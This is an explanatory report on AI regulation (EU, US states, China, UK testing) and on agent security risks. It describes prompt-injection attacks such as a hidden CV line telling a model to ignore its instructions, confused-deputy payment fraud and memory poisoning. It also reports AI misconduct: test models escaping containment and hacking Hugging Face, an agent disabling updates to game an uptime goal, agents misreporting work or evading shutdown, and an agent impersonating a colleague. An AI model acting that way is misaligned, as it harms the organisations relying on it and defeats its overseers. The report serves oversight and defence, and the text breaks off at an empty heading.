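Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, mostly its weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it processes in training. Each parameter takes part in about six operations per token. About two (a multiplication and an addition) happen as the text passes through the model, and about four happen when the algorithm works out how to adjust the weights.

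Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

The result is 3.6 times the EU threshold but only about a third of 10^26, the threshold in Executive Order 14110. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that the California and New York laws also use 10^26. The model would therefore face the EU's strictest tier but fall outside all three American measures. The developer would need to train a 400-billion-parameter model on about 42 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold.

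A much lower threshold helps determine whether a model is general-purpose. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives the Commission's indicative figure as 10^23 operations, combined with the ability to generate language, images or audio. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on the same 15 trillion tokens would use 9 × 10^22 operations, just below the threshold.

One advantage of compute as a legal test is that developers know the figure early. The December draft gave providers two weeks to notify the Commission after a model exceeded the compute threshold, or after they learned that it would. A capability test couldn't be applied until there was a model to examine, and people would argue about which examination to use.

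But the compute used to train a model is an unreliable guide to what it can do. Better algorithms and data get more ability out of the same number of operations. Some models also use only some of their parameters for each token. If only 40 billion of the 400 billion parameters were used for each token, the estimate would fall to 3.6 × 10^24, well under the EU threshold, although the model might be nearly as capable. A small model can learn from a large one's outputs using a fraction of the compute. Training compute also excludes the computation a model uses later, when it spends minutes or hours on a hard question.

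Training compute does not measure what a model can access, which is the most important omission for agents. Connecting a model to a payment system, for example, leaves its training compute unchanged. Training compute also does not measure how many people use a model, and a mediocre model that every hospital relies on may pose a greater public risk than a far more capable one in a laboratory.

The Act provides some ways to address these problems. The Commission can place a model in the top tier even if it falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria in the final law include a model's autonomy, its access to tools and the test of 10,000 business users that negotiators had removed from the main rule. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk. The Commission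 can also change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

### What developers owe under EU law

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The information given to companies should let the firm that sells refund agents learn what the model does badly before using it to handle customers' money. Providers of free and open-source models need only the copyright policy and the training summary, unless the model poses systemic risk.

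Providers in the top tier must also evaluate their models, test them by attacking them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. The legislators kept these duties general and left the detail to a Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, which nearly a thousand stakeholders helped draft. The Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign up must show that it complies with the Act in some other way. Companies that do sign up can use the Code to show compliance until Europe's standards bodies finish formal standards.

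The Code has three chapters. Those on transparency and copyright apply to every provider, while the one on safety and security applies only to the top tier. Under the safety chapter, a company writes down in advance how it will identify risks, what level of risk it will accept and what it will do if a model exceeds that level. It must examine four dangers in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also consider the model's autonomy and access to tools. Before release, it gives the EU's AI Office a report on the model, normally with evidence from independent evaluators.

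The Code also sets deadlines for first reports of serious incidents. A company has two days if its model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

According to Uuk, the more than twenty signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta declined to sign, and Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter. Critics doubt that a binding law should rely so heavily on a voluntary document, but the arrangement lets officials update expectations without reopening the Act, which took three years to pass and would take even longer to amend.

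The model chapter's duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). It can now demand information, evaluate a model, order changes, have a model taken off the market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In July 2026 the AI Office had more than 125 staff and a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to advise it. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short a time to tell how willing it is to use them against a large company.

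### California, New York and Illinois

California chose disclosure. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known by its bill number SB 53, in September 2025. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on "large" ones with annual revenue above $500 million. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the official digest. A large developer must:

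- publish a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of the risk from models it uses internally
- give staff a way to report dangers anonymously.

Developers above the compute threshold must report critical safety incidents and may not punish staff who warn the authorities of a catastrophic danger. The attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

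The duty to report on internal use is unusual because most product law begins when a company sells the product. AI companies often use their strongest models in their own research for months before releasing them, or never release them. The internal-use reports are confidential, and the public can't obtain them under California's records law.

According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, SB 53 requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks, defined as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. SB 53 doesn't set a level of safety that a model must meet, so a company could in principle comply by publishing a weak framework and following it faithfully.

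*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), written by a team of thirteen for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, defends this design. Ziosi argues that companies know the most about the technology, so the law relies on them to design their own precautions and show their evidence, while public bodies check what they say. The disclosures should help legislators write better rules later. The team is close to its subject, as one member now works at the California office that receives the reports and another at Anthropic. Even so, Ziosi concedes that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

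So far the law relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement. Newer California laws provide for accredited auditors and a register of them, but don't require any developer to hire an auditor (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on compulsory verification, auditors based inside the companies and emergency shutdown.

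When a company's own document supplies the rule, a regulator trying to settle a dispute must first decide what the company promised. This issue arose in an early dispute over SB 53. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune in February that a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI disputed this, saying that a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in the company's safety framework.

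In late July, two OpenAI models under internal testing escaped their closed environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the incident rules, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The public learned of the attack from OpenAI and outside investigators.

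LawAI, a legal research group, explained why. Three of SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as an injury or a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether the Hugging Face attack meets all of those conditions.

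This is a serious weakness in a law whose main purpose is to gather evidence. Regulators learn a great deal from near misses, and a rule that mostly applies after someone has been hurt will capture few of them. The EU Code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches applies even if no one is hurt. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a tougher law and moved towards California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that amendments adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026.

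New York's law still differs from California's in two important ways. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. New York will also have a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. The law's definition of an incident is much less of an advance. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists the same conditions about injury and deception as California's law, so New York would probably have had the same trouble with the Hugging Face attack.

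Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a law modelled on the other two on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Its main addition is a yearly audit of developers' safety practices by an independent third party (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*), a requirement that California dropped.

All three states have prepared for Congress to act. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that a developer may meet some state duties by following a substantially equivalent federal standard. As of September 2026, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law.

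### Reports to Washington and Beijing

The federal government briefly had its own reporting rules. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, based them on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their protections against theft of the model's weights, and their results from red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do harm. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

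Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, such a cluster would complete 10^26 operations in under twelve days. No publicly known model had reached 10^26 when Biden signed the order, so the order was designed for the next generation of models. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to make the reports quarterly, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

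China regulated faster and acted on a different concern. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023 and issued the final Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services with six other agencies in July. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt companies that only develop or use the technology internally. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", keep out content that threatens state power or national unity, prevent discrimination, use lawfully obtained training data and protect personal information.

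A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and spreading it, correct the model and report the matter. The filing works much like a licence, because the regulator publishes lists of services that have completed it. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

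The American order and the Chinese measures were therefore almost opposite in scope. The order required a handful of companies to report on the raw capability of powerful models, even ones they never released, but it would not have covered an ordinary chatbot with a large audience. The Chinese measures required hundreds of companies to report on what the public would see, however small the model, and exempted unreleased research, even on powerful models.

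China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require providers to add visible or audible labels to AI-generated text, images, audio and video that people might mistake for the real thing. Providers must also identify themselves in a hidden label in the file's metadata. Online platforms must check for these hidden labels and warn users when material is, or may be, AI-generated. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must then keep a record for at least six months.

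The EU's equivalent began to apply in August 2026. Providers have to mark generated content in a machine-readable form, and those with systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The European rules put more of the work on providers and the people who publish deepfakes, and less on platforms.

| Measure | Main reporting or labelling duty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
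| EU AI Act, model rules | Notice of a model above 10^25 operations within two weeks; serious incidents | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Model report before release; incidents within 2 to 15 days | Voluntary, in use since 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents within 15 days; risks from internal use | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Signed, in force from 1 January 2027 |
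| US Executive Order 14110 | Training plans, security of weights and red-team results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| China's generative AI measures | Security assessment and algorithm filing; illegal content | In force since 15 August 2023 |
| China's labelling rules | Visible and hidden labels on generated content | In force since 1 September 2025 |

### How a testing institute works

These regimes all depend heavily on what companies say about their own models. Britain announced its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 so that the government could examine models itself. The institute grew out of a taskforce that ministers had set up that spring with £100 million. The United States announced its own institute the same week and put it inside NIST.

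A British test usually starts with an agreement between the developer and the institute. The developer gives the institute access to a model, often before release, through the same kind of connection that a business customer would use, and normally keeps the weights. Sometimes it also provides a version with some safeguards removed, so that testers can see what the model could do for a user who got past those safeguards. The two sides negotiate how early the institute gets access and how extensive that access is.

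The institute then uses several methods, because each misses something. Automated question sets can quickly test, for example, whether a model can correct a mistake in a laboratory procedure. But a model that answers correctly may still be of little use to a beginner. Researchers can check this with an uplift study, which compares how well one group of people does a task with the model and another does it with ordinary internet access. To test a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, they may place it in a simulated network, give it tools and a target, and record how far it gets. Red teams attack the model's safeguards with trick prompts and measure how much skill and time it takes to obtain a forbidden answer.

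The institute first examined chemical and biological misuse, cyberattacks, autonomous behaviour, the strength of safeguards and effects on society. In late 2024, the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and published reports on both.

The developer usually sees the findings first and can fix problems before launch. Ministers and security officials may also see them, and the institute shares some work with partner governments. The public generally gets only a summary, because a full account of how a model helped with a pathogen would be dangerous, and because developers would hesitate to share unreleased models if their commercial secrets might be published. Outsiders therefore often can't check the institute's conclusions or learn which models it never saw.

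The institute is not a regulator and cannot compel a company to hand over a model. It doesn't certify models as safe, and it has said that developers remain responsible for releasing them. In April 2024 Politico reported that several leading developers had still not given it models to test before release, despite the promises made at Bletchley. Access improved later that year, but Parliament has passed no law that guarantees it.

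Supporters of the voluntary arrangement can point out that it gives government scientists early access to models. A company may share an unfinished model more readily with researchers than with an official who can fine it. But relying on developers' goodwill could also make an institute cautious, since embarrassing a developer may mean a longer wait for its next model. If testers find something alarming the day before a launch, they can warn the company and ministers but cannot stop the release.

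The EU's AI Office, unlike the British institute, can insist on evaluating a model and can fine a company that refuses. The Council presidency called it the "first body worldwide with powers to enforce rules on general-purpose AI models". But a provider does not need its permission to launch a model, and an order to withdraw one would normally come after people had begun to use it. California also sets no safety standard that a model must meet before release. Of the governments compared here, only China's requires a public AI service to complete an official procedure before it opens, and it designed that procedure chiefly to control what the service tells people.

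## Why the ability to act creates new risks

The testing institutes at first focused mostly on models. They tested a model's knowledge, how much it could help a criminal, and how easily a user could get past its safeguards. With an agent, the danger also depends on which accounts it can reach and who can send it text. The American cyber security agency CISA (2026) released guidance on these risks on 1 May, jointly with the National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The six agencies sort the risks into five categories: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. The categories overlap, and the agencies illustrate them with invented scenarios instead of real cases, but the scenarios are detailed enough to trace where each failure begins.

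### Privilege and the confused deputy

In the agencies' scenario for privilege risks, an organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. Staff want it to work without interruptions, so they give it broad access to the finance system, email and contracts. They review these permissions only once, when they install the agent. Over time, other agents come to rely on its output and accept its actions without checking them.

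Suppose an attacker breaks into a minor tool that a procurement agent uses to look up delivery times. The tool cannot make payments, so it has little protection. But the agent reads whatever the tool returns, and the attacker uses it to send the agent carefully worded requests. The agent then alters a contract and approves a payment. The finance system confirms that the agent is allowed to approve payments and releases the money.

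No alert goes off when the procurement agent approves the fraudulent payment. The audit log is accurate, and because the agent had the authority to approve the payment, an auditor looking for unauthorised access would find none. To detect the fraud, the auditor would need to know where the request came from, but the log records only the trusted agent's identity.

Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program with high privileges that misuses them on behalf of someone with lower ones. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) bases the idea on an incident at Tymshare, which rented out computer time. Customers shared a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The company had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory, where it recorded usage statistics. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging information. One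 customer entered the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory as the statistics. The compiler overwrote the billing records because it had permission to change that file, even though the customer didn't.

Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and could not keep them separate. A special check for the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. Hardy preferred to have customers pass along the right to use a file with its name, so that a request could never carry more authority than the customer had. The procurement agent has the same weakness. It combines its employer's authority with requests from a tool, and the finance system cannot distinguish between them.

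Privilege risk is therefore an old security problem that agents make worse. The standard defence is least privilege, which gives a person or program only the access its task requires. This is harder to apply to agents, because organisations want them for varied work and cannot list the steps in advance. An agent with narrow permissions keeps stopping to ask for more, which the organisation in the scenario wanted to avoid.

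Stolen identities create a similar risk. Agents prove who they are with secret keys, and an organisation may let several agents share one key or leave the same key in place for years. A thief who copies the key can act as a trusted agent. Monitoring software that looks for abnormal behaviour may not detect the thief until they do something unusual.

### Design and configuration

In the next scenario, an agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up accounts. Its owners add a scheduling component from an outside supplier without reviewing it thoroughly, and give it broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component and requests sensitive account functions. The agent should check each request, but it relies on permission decisions it stored earlier. Because the agent is poorly isolated from neighbouring agents, the attacker can move on to those that handle billing and refunds.

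A system that checks permissions once and then keeps honoring them is like an office guard who checks visitors at nine in the morning and then lets them into every room all day. Outdated permissions, unvetted suppliers and poorly divided networks also cause problems in conventional systems, so this category of risk is the least new.

Agents make such mistakes easier to overlook. In a conventional refund program, the programmer knows where the code calls the payment function and can put a check there. An agent chooses its own sequence of actions and may call the payment tool after a series of steps that nobody considered. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that fixed permission checks often miss the context of these decisions.

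### Prompt injection

An attacker may be able to misuse an agent without breaking into anything. The agencies describe an agent that installs security updates and can write to any file on the company's computers. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, which record traffic in and out of the network. The agent does both, deleting possible evidence, because its permissions allow the deletion and nothing requires it to check whether the insider is authorized to request it.

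The insider had a legitimate way to instruct the agent, but prompt injection lets anyone whose text the agent reads instruct it too. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of recruitment software. The developer writes an instruction to score each CV against the job's requirements, and the software sends it to the model in the same text as a candidate's CV. If the candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to disregard its instructions and approve the application, the model may do so.

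This can happen because the model receives a single sequence of tokens and predicts what should come next. Nothing in that process firmly separates the developer's instructions from the candidate's text, which the model is only meant to assess. Training can make a model favour the developer's instructions, but it won't always do so, and attackers can look for the exceptions.

Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a command into a form on a website and the database runs it. Engineers can prevent SQL injection by sending the visitor's entry separately from the website's own command, so that the database treats the entry as data, whatever it contains. David C argues that current language models have no equivalent separation, and that developers may therefore never eliminate prompt injection in the same way.

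Developers can make attacks harder by marking outside text as data, training models to give it less weight, and scanning for suspicious content. However, a filter that blocks known phrases is weak because an attacker can reword the same request in many ways. An attacker can also keep trying, often just by sending another email.

Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection because they are built on language models, and their tools increase the damage it can do. A deceived agent may send money rather than just give a bad answer, as a chatbot would. David C advises designers to consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's colleagues could change their system to keep the compiler's two kinds of authority separate. Nobody has yet found a comparable fix for language models, so the more dependable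 protections use the surrounding software to limit what the model can do.

Long-term memory can delay the harm from an attack on an agent. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a malicious document can corrupt an agent's memory during a routine web search and influence an unrelated session weeks later. An investigator who examines only the session in which the harm occurred may never find the document. The earliest generative AI products could not fail in this way because they had no long-term memory.

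### Gaming the goal and hiding the result

An agent can cause harm without an attacker. In the agencies' example, an agent must maximise uptime, the time a system is running. Security updates often require a restart, which counts as downtime, so the agent disables the updates, leaving the system open to attack.

This is specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. It can happen without any hostile aim on the agent's part. Here, the owner wanted a reliable and secure service but gave the agent a measurable substitute as its goal, leaving out a condition that a human technician would probably have assumed. The mistake is easy to make. The agencies themselves give "minimise downtime for this server" as an example of an agent's goal elsewhere in the same guidance.

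*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) separates goal autonomy, which stays with the user, from solution autonomy, the freedom to choose how to reach the goal. Specification gaming arises from solution autonomy. If an agent disables updates to meet its goal, the owner could add a rule against doing so, but the agent might then postpone them indefinitely. Removing its permission to change update settings would work better, although an agent whose job includes updates needs some control over them.

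Specification gaming, in which a system exploits a badly chosen score, is an old problem in machine learning. Researchers saw game-playing programs do this long before ChatGPT, and employees do much the same with sales targets. When AI can act, the problem moves from games and experiments to systems that people depend on.

The agencies also warn that agents may act in ways that humans "would interpret as" deceptive, a description that does not depend on what a model intends. An agent may behave differently under evaluation, misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down, or conceal a security flaw it should report. The agencies attribute some of this behaviour to designers optimising agents for important tests, which can lead agents to adapt to the test situation.

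A false report can do damage whatever its cause. If the update agent reports that it patched 400 laptops when it patched only 380, its manager will leave 20 vulnerable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Smyth and colleagues in which, in 68% of runs, coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review. In 80% of those runs, or more than half of all runs, the agents gave a misleading account of the work, either by claiming a complete review or by not disclosing the gap.

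Language models produced false statements before anyone gave them tools, but false reports matter more with agents because a supervisor may have little other information about what happened. Malware authors have long written programs that behave innocently under inspection. With an agent, similar behaviour may emerge from training without anyone having programmed it, which is a less familiar problem for security teams.

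### How small errors compound

Long tasks give even a well-designed agent many chances to go wrong. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability p, and that success at one step does not affect the chance of success at another. The probability of completing n steps without an error is then p multiplied by itself n times:

P(no errors) = p^n

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
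|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | Below 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of a run without errors falls below half at the 69th step. The difference between 99% and 99.9% is hard to notice in a short demonstration, but over 100 steps an agent at 99% will usually make a mistake, while one at 99.9% usually won't. If the shop's refund agent takes eight steps at 99% each, about 8% of its cases will contain an error. The formula doesn't measure harm, because some of those errors will be trivial, such as a clumsy sentence in an email.

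An industry leader interviewed for *Governing AI Agents* (Mohanty, 2026) suggested multiplying the probability of error at each step by the number of steps. This is a good approximation for short tasks, and it also gives 8% for the refund. But over 100 steps it gives a 100% chance of error, when the correct figure is 63%.

Real errors are not independent. Suppose that half of an agent's tasks are routine and never go wrong, while the other half are unusual and have a 98% success rate per step. The average step still succeeds 99% of the time. Over 100 steps, though, the share of tasks without an error is:

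0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.98^100 ≈ 0.57

The agent completes 57% of claims without an error, rather than the 37% expected if its errors were spread evenly, because the errors cluster in the same claims. But it fails on 87% of unusual claims. A company that tested it only on routine claims would see no errors and have no warning of these failures.

Dependence between steps can also make results worse than the formula predicts. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports four experiments on two openly available models. In each experiment, the models were less accurate on the same opening steps of an artificial task when the whole task was twice as long. Longer lists of material in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the effect. A 99% success rate measured on short tasks may therefore be too optimistic for long ones.

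Self-correction raises an agent's success rate. If an agent with a 1% error rate per step repairs half its errors before they matter, its effective success rate rises to 99.5% per step, and it completes about 61% of 100-step tasks correctly. If it repairs nine out of ten, it completes about 90%.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a slightly more realistic model. At each step, a run without errors has a 3% chance of picking one up, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. If the agent never recovers from errors, only about a tenth of runs avoid irreversible failure for 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about six tenths do. The rates are assumed, but the results show why noticing mistakes can matter as much as avoiding them.

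The same researchers also examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Errors typically entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through a run. Evidence against the error appeared before the failure in 72% of the runs, but the agents did not act on it in 88% of those cases. An agent or a tool raised an alarm in 31% of all the runs, but the error always remained. An AI model annotated the runs. Because the sample contains only failures, it cannot show how often agents catch their mistakes and succeed. The results do suggest that failing agents often had the information they needed to catch their errors.

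In one reported run at a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The agent had more privileges than it needed, messaged the wrong person and failed to check what it had done.

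Researchers have not settled whether an agent's risk of failure rises or falls during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested as a starting point that it stays constant. Doubling a task's length would then square the chance of success, so an agent that succeeded on half of one-hour tasks would succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord abandoned that assumption in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after a new analysis of results from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, indicated that the risk declined.

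Zhao shows that such results cannot establish a decline, because they compare different tasks of different lengths. The danger also seems to fade in the mixture of routine and unusual tasks above, where the success rate drops to 57% over the first 100 steps but only to 51% over the next 100. But every unusual task still carries a 2% risk of failure at every step.

The uncertainty is greatest for work that needs high reliability. Ord compares two curves that fit the METR results about equally well, but their predictions of the longest task an agent can complete 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls the assumption that errors are independent a useful baseline but not an established law. It finds that agents tend either to do well or to go badly off course, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict which.

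Even a corrected error may leave damage. Suppose the refund agent sends a payment but the confirmation gets lost. An ordinary program can safely repeat the request with the same reference number, which lets the bank recognise a duplicate. An agent's model may write a slightly different request, which the bank may treat as another payment. Resetting the agent to an earlier state would not bring the money back. In tests by Sah and colleagues, cited by Wang and colleagues, simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the external effect in 53% of trials.

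### Failures that spread between agents

The agencies' structural scenario has separate agents for planning, retrieving information and carrying out tasks. A small flaw in the software that co-ordinates them makes them hand unclear tasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Parts of it begin to fail, and some agents invent information that others accept as true. One agent then picks a malicious or badly configured tool, which sends harmful instructions back into the system. A second agent is compromised, and sensitive data leaks.

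Each agent treats another's output as a reasonable basis for its own work, so an early mistake gains credibility as it passes from one agent to the next, and no single bug explains the whole sequence. Prompt injection can spread the same way. Wang and colleagues cite experiments by Pulipaka and colleagues in which malicious content in shared material reached 60–80% of agents over up to eight handoffs.

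The arrangement of agents makes a large difference to how well a system withstands faults. Zhou and colleagues deliberately introduced faults into messages between agents, over 29,000 runs in all. According to Wang and colleagues, systems in which agents worked in a chain or a hierarchy kept only about 3% task success under these faults. Systems with a flat structure kept 53%, because the correct information could still arrive by another path. But 21% of failures gave no immediate signal, so an operator watching for error messages would have missed them.

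Adding an agent to check the work therefore helps only if it can notice what the others miss. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of errors will get past both. But if they run on the same model and read the same faulty document, they may miss nearly the same 10%.

External tools give attackers another way to compromise an agent. Agents often choose a tool by reading its description, and the agencies warn that agents select tools with persuasive descriptions more often. An attacker can publish a malicious tool under a name that resembles a trusted one, much as criminals register misspellings of well-known web addresses.

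Cascading failures are an old problem in power grids and computer networks. In systems of AI agents, false information can also spread from one agent to the next. Conventional software can verify that a message arrived intact, but the message may still be false, and the agent receiving it may have no good way to tell. This makes multi-agent failure one of the newer risks in the guidance, although engineers already know the value of independent routes and barriers between components.

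### Accountability and the human supervisor

When several agents share a task, it can be hard to tell which one made a mistake. In a refund system, one agent might misread the purchase date, another might apply the policy correctly to that date, and a third might pay the claim. Each may have followed its own instructions. The agencies note that agents can also create sub-agents that operators do not see, and that tools may take actions the monitoring system does not cover.

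Logs may not be enough to explain an agent's error, because its long chains of text can produce enormous records with much repetition. Running the task again may not reproduce the fault, since a model can respond differently to the same prompt. Asking the agent for its reasons is also unreliable. Reed and colleagues note that a language model will give a plausible explanation that need not reflect how it reached its decision. An organisation that cannot reconstruct an error will struggle to prevent the next one, whoever is legally responsible.

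Opaque models and badly kept logs were problems before agents. Delegation makes them worse by spreading one decision over many components, and the agencies say this can happen faster than people can monitor it.

Organisations often rely on a human supervisor to catch what other controls miss. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems, in which 74% depended mainly on human evaluation and 68% took no more than ten steps before a person intervened. If an agent got each step right 99% of the time, it would complete ten steps without error about 90% of the time, so frequent intervention limits how far errors compound if the supervisor notices them.

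That condition is hard to meet. Suppose an employee reviews 300 refunds a day from an agent that handles 99% correctly. Three decisions will be wrong, and they may look as polished as the other 297. This strongly encourages automation bias. Improving the agent to 99.9% would leave about one bad decision every three days, which gives the reviewer even less reason to stay alert. Reed and colleagues call the likely outcome rubber-stamping.

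People who supervise an agent attentively may still miss its mistakes. Wang and colleagues describe a controlled study in which Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people oversee a coding agent. The participants were confident but missed defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a particular fault. For example, someone who checks only that a refund email is polite and the form is complete will not discover that the agent looked up the wrong order.

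Aviation has struggled with over-reliance on automation for decades. Agents extend the problem to ordinary office work, where the supervisor may have less training than a pilot and many more decisions to review.

### Are agent risks new?

The six agencies regard agents as IT systems like any other, and argue that ordinary cyber security should include agent security. Security teams already have methods for controlling access, layering defences, monitoring systems and responding to incidents. The procurement scenario supports the agencies' case, because narrower permissions or better protection of the minor tool could have prevented or limited the fraud, and neither measure requires special knowledge of language models.

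Chu, whose survey covers 116 papers, puts more weight on what has changed, arguing that agents face new kinds of threat and not just larger versions of the threats to language models. Actions that are each authorised can cause harm in combination. For example, an agent may have permission to read a customer file and to send email, and a system that checks each action separately could let it email the file to a stranger. Attacks can also pass through a component that the defence doesn't monitor, and a malicious instruction can stay in memory for weeks before it takes effect.

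Much of this is new only compared with a chatbot that has no tools or memory. Malware can also lie dormant, and many companies already use software to stop employees from emailing confidential files. Chu's claim that some threats have no direct analogue in traditional software security therefore seems too strong. Mohanty takes a middle position that the established categories of AI risk still apply, but agents may amplify those risks.

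Many controls assume a human worker, and the agencies concede that these controls do not always work for AI agents. A company may require two signatures on a large payment because two people are unlikely to make the same mistake or agree to the same fraud, but two agents built on the same model might do either. Managers also expect employees to question strange requests and to work slowly enough for somebody to intervene.

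Reed and colleagues, whose project Microsoft funds, argue that agents are less predictable than employees. An agent may confuse correlation with causation or accept risks that its user would refuse, and the user may be unable to notice or correct this. Their argument is legal and conceptual rather than based on measurements, and employees can be unpredictable too. However, employers have had only a few years to learn how agents fail, compared with centuries for people.

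There is less disagreement about particular failures. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a framework developed partly at Singapore's government technology agency, traces failures to outside manipulation, faulty tools or resources, and the agent itself. Existing security practices help more with the first two than with an agent that makes a poor decision within its authority. Least privilege, which limits an agent to the permissions its task requires, can cap what a procurement agent spends, but the agent must still be able to buy things and may choose badly. For now, the agencies would restrict agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out the procurement agent in their own example.

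## What tests and incidents have shown about agents

By the end of 2026, there were real cases to compare with the six agencies' invented scenarios. In some, an agent did its job badly. In others, an agent did things that neither its developer nor its user intended, such as breaking into a real company when its task was to solve a puzzle. There were also agents that did what criminals told them to do. The distinction is useful because a shop can stop using an agent that loses money, but it can't retrain a model that acts recklessly or control which tools thieves use.

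### Failures at ordinary work

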